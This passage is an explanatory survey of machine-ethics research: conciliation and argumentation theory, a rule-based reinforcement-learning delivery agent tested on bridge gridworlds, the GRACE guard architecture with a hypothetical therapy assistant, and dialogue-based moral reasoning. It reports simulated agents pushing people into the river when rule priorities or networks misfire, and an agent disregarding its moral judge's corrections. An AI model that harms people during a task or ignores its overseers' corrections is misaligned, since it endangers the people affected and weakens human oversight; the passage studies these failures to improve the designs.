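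Suppose two equally careful members of an ethics committee disagree about whether the robot may lie to cheer up the patient. If each applies the disagreement rule, neither keeps a view. When an undercutting argument defeated the promise rule, the man had no duty to his friend and nothing to apologise for. Here the undercutting argument affects only the members' trust in their own reasoning, so the duty not to lie may still exist, and the robot should not treat their lack of a view as permission. Averaging their original judgements would give the robot something to act on, but only if each member could put a number on how good or bad the lie would be.

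It is also harder to establish that two people are equally reliable about ethics. The friends can check their past sums with a calculator, but anyone who checks the committee's past verdicts has to make moral judgements of their own.

Conciliatory views face a well-known objection when someone disputes the views themselves. In Knoks's example, a philosopher believes in free will and in conciliation. Milo, an equal on the first subject, denies free will, and Evelyn, an equal on the second, rejects conciliation. If the philosopher accepts conciliation, the disagreement with Evelyn undercuts the philosopher's reasoning for conciliation. But without conciliation, the disagreement no longer undercuts that reasoning, which then supports conciliation again.

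A default theory with this loop has no proper scenario, so a program that accepts whatever holds in every proper scenario will accept every statement, because there is no scenario in which one fails. Knoks avoids this by using Dung's preferred extensions. The argument that undercuts conciliation relies on conciliation, so it defeats itself and cannot belong to any extension. It still defeats the argument for conciliation, and no other argument defeats it, so the argument for conciliation cannot belong to an extension either. The argument for free will is also excluded, because no acceptable argument defends it against the one based on Milo's disagreement, and the philosopher therefore gives up belief in both conciliation and free will.

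It seems odd to give up a belief in free will because of a principle one no longer accepts. Knoks replies that the case leaves out how confident the philosopher is in each piece of reasoning, so he adds a ranking of confidence. Under the weakest-link principle, an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, and it can defeat another argument only if it is at least as strong. The philosopher then gives up conciliation only if she is no more confident in it than in the claim that Evelyn's disagreement is genuine. She gives up her belief in free will only if she is no more confident in it than in either conciliation or the claim that Milo's disagreement is genuine.

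The same rules would let a committee member keep her view that lying to patients is wrong, even after an equally reliable colleague rejects it, if she is surer of that view than that she should defer to her colleagues. The robot could use her verdict, but not to calculate expected choiceworthiness, because it would know only which of the two judgements she trusts more, not by how much.

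## Running and learning the rules in working agents

Even if the ethics committee agrees that the robot ought not to lie to patients, somebody still has to build this rule into a machine that acts in small steps, such as turning a wheel or sending a message. Engineers train many such machines by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns a policy for choosing the actions that earn the most reward. Baum and colleagues add moral rules to such an agent without converting them into rewards. Their September 2024 paper describes the design but reports no experiments. Lisa Dargasz, one of its authors, built and tested a version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a thesis released in July 2025.

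### One decision from start to finish

The delivery agent at the bridge can move up, down, left or right, stay still, or pull someone out of a neighbouring square of water. Suppose it stands just above a person on the bridge while somebody else is drowning further down. Its program then works through six stages:

1. *Facts.* The simulation supplies the facts that a person is on the bridge and a person is drowning.
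2. *Triggered rules.* These facts trigger the waiting rule and the drowning rule.
3. *Conflicts.* For each obligation, the program has a list of steps that could begin to fulfil it. A rescue can begin only with "down", while waiting allows every step except "down". The lists have no step in common, so the program adds the fact that it cannot both wait and rescue.
4. *Accepted oughts.* The program finds the proper scenarios, as Horty defines them, and adopts one.
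5. *Permitted steps.* It keeps only the steps that are on the list of every obligation in that scenario. Engineers call such a filter a shield.
6. *Choice.* The agent takes the permitted step that its delivery policy rates highest.

If the drowning rule ranks higher, "down" is the only permitted step, and the agent pushes the person off the bridge on its way to the rescue. If the agent adopts the waiting rule, five steps remain permitted, and it may move left because that brings it closer to its destination.

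In the third stage, the program infers that two duties are incompatible, which the modeller had to state by hand in the roadside case. But it compares only the next step for each duty. If two people are drowning in different places and the route to each begins with "down", the program finds no conflict until the routes divide, even when there is time to save only one of them.

Dargasz treats not pushing anyone as a constraint and rescuing someone as a goal. A shield enforces the constraint by blocking dangerous steps, and otherwise leaves the agent free to deliver its package. For the goal, a separate neural network, which she trained to reach people in the water quickly, takes control until nobody is left there. A shield could not enforce every goal. Suppose the person in the water cannot climb out but is in no danger of drowning. The agent ought to pull them out eventually, but no single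 delay violates that obligation, so a shield that blocks only violations would let the agent put off the rescue forever.

### When scenarios tie

When neither rule outranks the other, the agent picks at random. Dargasz's reason is that an agent that refused to pick would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally tempting piles of hay.

The published procedure draws a new rule at every step, which favours the option the agent cannot reverse. Suppose the person stays on the bridge for three steps, and the agent stands still whenever it draws the waiting rule. The chance of drawing that rule three times in a row is (1/2)³, or 12.5%, so the agent has an 87.5% chance of pushing the person even though each draw is fair. A designer could prevent this by making the agent keep its choice until the facts change.

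### How a correction becomes a rule

The agent starts with no moral rules. A *moral judge*, which can be a person, a group or another program, monitors its behaviour. When the agent does something wrong, the judge reports which obligation the agent should have followed and which fact was the reason. The agent then adds a rule from that fact to that obligation, unless it already has that rule, and ranks it above every rule in the scenario the agent had adopted.

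Suppose the agent passes a drowning person, and the judge tells it that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The agent adds the drowning rule. Later it faces the dilemma on the bridge, follows the waiting rule, and receives the same correction. Because it already has the drowning rule, it only ranks that rule above the waiting rule. Baum and colleagues expect people to find the judge's role easy, because telling someone what they did wrong and why is an ordinary form of criticism.

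The ranking step can give a new rule the wrong priority, because it places the rule above even those that did not conflict with it. Suppose the agent is avoiding a person on the bridge when it passes some litter, and the judge reports that it should have picked the litter up. The litter rule now outranks the rule against pushing people, so the next time someone stands between the agent and a piece of litter, the agent will push them into the river to reach it.

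A second correction makes matters worse. The judge reports that the agent should not have pushed anyone, so the agent ranks the rule against pushing above the litter rule. But the procedure never removes priorities, so each rule now outranks the other. Both are defeated in every scenario, which leaves the empty scenario as the only proper one, and the agent continues its delivery under no moral obligation. The judge was consistent, so the contradiction came from the learning rule and not from inconsistent human feedback, which Baum and colleagues acknowledge is an unsolved problem. Ranking a new rule only above rules that conflict with it in the case at hand would avoid the contradiction.

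### The bridge experiments

For her main test, Dargasz used a seven-by-seven grid. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the lower shore and may fall in. The judge was a program whose fixed rules ranked rescuing people above not pushing them. After training the networks, she let the agent receive corrections for 100 episodes and then tested it on 1,000 more.

She compared it with an agent that learned only from rewards. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed a method to calculate how heavily to weight the moral rewards so that the best policy would always prioritize them over the delivery.

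| Result in 1,000 episodes | Agent with moral rules | Agent with moral rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with rules detected a conflict in exactly 44 episodes, so it pushed people only when its priority order required it. The other agent found a better solution. People in this simulation take a fixed time to drown, and the agent learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also learned where the person on the shore would fall in, and went there to wait. The agent with rules rescued fewer people because it often finished its delivery before the person fell in.

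Dargasz argues that the second agent learned a quirk of the simulation. A real robot would not know how long a swimmer could stay afloat, so hurrying to the rescue may be the more defensible policy. To test this policy under uncertainty, she made drowning random and gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing the person off. She then started the agent in the dilemma 1,000 times at each setting.

| Chance of drowning at each step | People pushed | Rescues |
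|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 11% | 458 | 719 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

Dargasz considers it an advantage that the agent's priorities don't suddenly change between 10% and 11%, a difference with little moral significance. An agent trained on rewards might change its behaviour at any such point. But the same rigidity is a fault at 30%, where the agent pushed somebody more often than it completed a rescue. Its rules can't account for probabilities, whereas the program in the library test could weigh them. Dargasz accepts that an agent should in principle be able to consider likely consequences.

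The rules also don't ensure that the networks carry them out properly. In a version with two bridges, Dargasz trained the agent while a person stood permanently on the left bridge, then moved the person to the right one. The agent pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 episodes and detected no conflicts. It still had the rule against pushing, but the network that predicts dangerous steps had learned to expect danger only on the left. Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the agent then completed only 586 of 1,000 deliveries because its delivery policy still headed for the right bridge. With a new delivery policy as well, it completed all 1,000.

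Both agents performed poorly when people began falling into the water from a bridge instead of the shore, because both had learned to go to the shore. The agent with rules made 99 rescues in the 396 episodes with someone in the water, and the agent with rewards made 61 in 791. Although the modular design did not prevent the failure, it made the agent with rules easier to repair. Only its rescue network needed retraining, while the agent with rewards needed newly calculated rewards and a complete retraining.

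The agent and the judge could have the same rules but differ about what following them involved. The judge expected the agent to stay off an occupied bridge and to rescue whoever had fallen in first. The networks learned only to avoid pushing people in, and to rescue the nearest person first. If the agent pushed someone in while hurrying to a rescue, it pulled that person out before continuing. The judge objected, but the agent ignored these corrections because it already had the rules they contained.

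All of these results come from small grids with two moral rules. The largest grid was nine squares by nine, with three bridges and four people. On it, the agent made 568 rescues in 577 episodes with someone in the water. The simulation supplied the moral facts without error, and no human acted as judge. The experiments show that the parts can work together, but not that people can teach a robot sound priorities or that the method would work on a real bridge.

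### GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to almost any kind of agent, including language models. GRACE has three parts. A *moral module* uses explicit rules to work out which types of action are permissible. A *decision-making module*, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action. A *guard* checks that the action belongs to a permissible type and can block it if it doesn't. A *moral advisor* has the same role as the moral judge.

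The rules now have variables, so one rule can cover many cases. The paper's example is TherapAI, a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two rules:

- Privacy rule: X is sensitive information about the patient ⇒ protect X.
- Wish rule: the patient has expressed the wish X ⇒ follow X.

A patient writes to the assistant that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message reveals where the patient will be, so it triggers the privacy rule. No rule requires the assistant to get help, and doing so would disclose the patient's location, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor then reports that the assistant should have raised the alarm because the harm was foreseeable. In response, the moral module adds a reporting rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule the message had triggered.

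In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The reporting rule and the wish rule conflict, and neither ranks higher. The moral module permits both options and leaves the choice to the decision-making module instead of drawing at random. The decision-making module can estimate how likely the patient is to go through with the plan and whether an intervention would succeed. If it decides to call for help, the guard blocks the call if the telephone number does not belong to an emergency service.

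Breaking ties this way uses information that a random draw ignores. But it weakens the separation that GRACE is meant to provide, because the module pursuing the assistant's ordinary goals now decides whether to act on a threat of self-harm. If that module's training rewarded patients' satisfaction, it might follow the patient's wish for the wrong reason.

The tie also depends on the order of the messages. If the second message had come first, it would have triggered both the privacy rule and the wish rule, and the advisor's correction would have ranked reporting above both, leaving no tie. The same messages and advice can therefore produce different priorities when the order changes.

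GRACE handles corrections better than the bridge agent, which discarded objections to how its networks behaved. When the advisor objects, GRACE's moral module checks whether it permitted the wrong type of action or another module failed to follow its verdict, then sends the correction to the module responsible.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with this hypothetical assistant but do not test it in that scenario. They cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They leave it to later work to measure how reliable the system is, how much it slows an agent down, and how well it learns from real human advisors.

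### Deciding what counts as harm

The reporting rule applies only if harm is foreseeable, and someone or something has to decide whether it is. A patient who says they will run a marathon on a sprained ankle may well injure themselves, but few people would call an ambulance in advance. The bridge simulation did not have this difficulty because it labelled each person in the water.

*How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (Licato, 2021) describes a guard robot enforcing the rule "No vehicles in the park". The robot confiscates a child's toy car. The residents' association limits the rule to motorised vehicles, and the robot then counts a wheelchair as a violation. After further changes to the rule, it obstructs an ambulance. "Vehicle" is *open-textured*: however carefully we define it, the definition may give no right answer in some cases. Rewriting the definition does not solve the problem, because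 the new words are open-textured too.

Training a neural network on thousands of labelled cases helps the robot recognise ordinary vehicles, but does not give it a reason for its decisions about borderline ones. When several small mopeds arrive, the network rates each about 50% likely to be a vehicle. The robot bans those at 50.01% and ignores those at 49.99%. An engineer could trace the difference to something like colour or noise, but that would not justify treating the riders differently.

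Licato proposes that machines should compare arguments for rival interpretations, as lawyers do, and act on the interpretation that the least defeasible arguments support. Suppose the association bans devices louder than 75 decibels, with reasonable exceptions for ethical or emergency reasons. A group arrives for its annual charity picnic on scooters that emit 75.1 decibels. Arguments for an exception include:

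- *ordinary meaning*: supporting a charity is an ethical reason;
- *precedent*: the association has overlooked tiny breaches at annual events before;
- *analogy*: the police do not stop drivers for exceeding a speed limit of 75 by 0.1.

Arguments against an exception include:

- *technical meaning*: 75.1 is more than 75;
- *purpose*: the rule exists to limit noise;
- *intention*: the association meant exceptions to be rare and urgent.

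A program could write each of these as a defeasible rule and put the resulting arguments in the same graph as its moral arguments. For the marathon runner, it could argue from ordinary meaning that a worse sprain is harm. An argument from purpose could undercut that argument, on the ground that the reporting rule exists to prevent grave injuries. The program would still need a way to rank ordinary meaning against purpose, and lawyers also disagree about how to do that.

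Language models could supply both the facts and the arguments. One could recognise from a patient's message that harm is foreseeable, as TherapAI's moral module has to, or write a list of arguments like the one about the scooters. Jahn and colleagues give no error rate for the step from message to fact. Small errors add up, as they did with the three uncertain premises at the roadside. A model that was right about each fact 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get ten facts right together only about 60% of the time. GRACE's guard might not catch a mistake, because it checks whether the assistant's action fits the verdict, and a false report of harm would make an unnecessary emergency call permissible.

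Asking a model directly for a moral verdict has different drawbacks. Jahn and colleagues describe the Delphi experiment, which trained a model on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. Delphi predicted moral judgements with high accuracy but had systematic biases. Combining it with symbolic reasoning made its answers more consistent and more robust on cases designed to mislead it.

A designer who uses a model's arguments should enter their premises as ordinary premises, which can be attacked, and not as axioms. If a model invents a precedent about charity picnics and the designer enters it as an axiom, no later evidence can remove it. Entering it as an ordinary premise helps only if somebody checks the association's records.

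### The cost of computing a verdict

Baum and colleagues describe a procedure that tests every possible scenario, and *n* rules produce 2ⁿ scenarios. The bridge agent's two rules produce only four, but twenty rules would produce 1,048,576 and forty about a trillion. The rules in this design depend only on observed facts, so a program could first discard the rules that those facts do not trigger. If the facts triggered only five of forty rules, the program would have 32 scenarios to test.

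Reasoning with richer theories is inherently difficult. Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that, in the original default logic on which Horty builds, deciding whether at least one belief set contains a given statement is, on standard assumptions, harder than an NP-complete problem.

Systems that build explicit arguments face another difficulty, because a few rules can produce a huge number of arguments. Suppose a conclusion takes a chain of twenty steps, and two different rules support each step. Choosing one rule for each step gives 2²⁰ arguments for the same conclusion, more than a million from only 40 rules. Programs can avoid building them all by working directly with the rules or assumptions.

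The computing time then depends on what the program has to find out. In 2002, Yannis Dimopoulos, Bernhard Nebel and Francesca Toni analysed assumption-based argumentation, the system that Baldi and colleagues later used for the care robot. With simple if–then rules, deciding whether some preferred extension supports a claim is NP-complete, and deciding whether every preferred extension supports it is harder still. Computing the grounded extension from a graph is much faster, taking time that grows only polynomially with the number of arguments. Basic defeasible logic takes even less time. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can find all the conclusions of a set of rules and facts in time proportional to their length.

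The methods that need little computation are the cautious ones, which give no verdict when conflicting arguments tie. An agent that must act within a second could compute the grounded extension first and search for preferred extensions only if the grounded extension gives no verdict.

Methods without rules can also be slow. On the nine-by-nine grid, the calculation of weights for the moral rewards was still running after two hours, when Dargasz stopped it.

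### Moral reasoning by dialogue

The moral judge tells the agent what it should have done, but the agent cannot ask why or disagree. In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil proposes a two-way exchange in which people and machines work out difficult ethical questions together, so that human values inform the machine's reasoning. He draws on the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments and evaluate those of others. On their account, people reasoning alone tend to look for support for what they already believe. They do better in groups, if everyone wants to find the truth or the right decision, because others look for counterarguments.

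In Modgil's model, participants can make claims, ask for reasons, give arguments, concede points and withdraw statements. Suppose the park robot claims that the scooters must leave, and a rider asks why. The question counts as an attack, because anyone who makes a claim has to support it. The robot answers that the scooters are louder than 75 decibels. The rider replies that a charity picnic is an ethical reason for an exception.

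A move is winning if every attack on it is losing, so a move that nobody has attacked is winning. At this point the rider's reply and question are winning, and the robot's argument and claim are losing. If the robot then argues that the association meant exceptions only for urgent cases, the status of every earlier move reverses and the robot's claim is winning.

These results match Dung's tests if the participants put forward every permitted argument they could build from what anyone has said. A claim then wins exactly when the graph of those arguments justifies it. People rarely argue so thoroughly. A rider who forgets the precedent about annual events may lose an argument he should have won, and a machine that can produce hundreds of arguments has an advantage over him even when it is wrong.

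Argument schemes can reduce this disadvantage, because a program can use their critical questions to prompt people for objections. Researchers have built such a dialogue system to help clinicians argue about whether a donated organ suits a particular patient. Modgil reports that the general schemes were often too vague to guide the clinicians, so the system needed special ones about the safety of medical actions. His paper only proposes joint moral reasoning between people and machines. He saw processing ordinary language by computer as a main obstacle, and language models have since made that much easier. But a fluent machine can also persuade people of a bad argument, so the condition that everyone wants the right decision must hold for the machine too.
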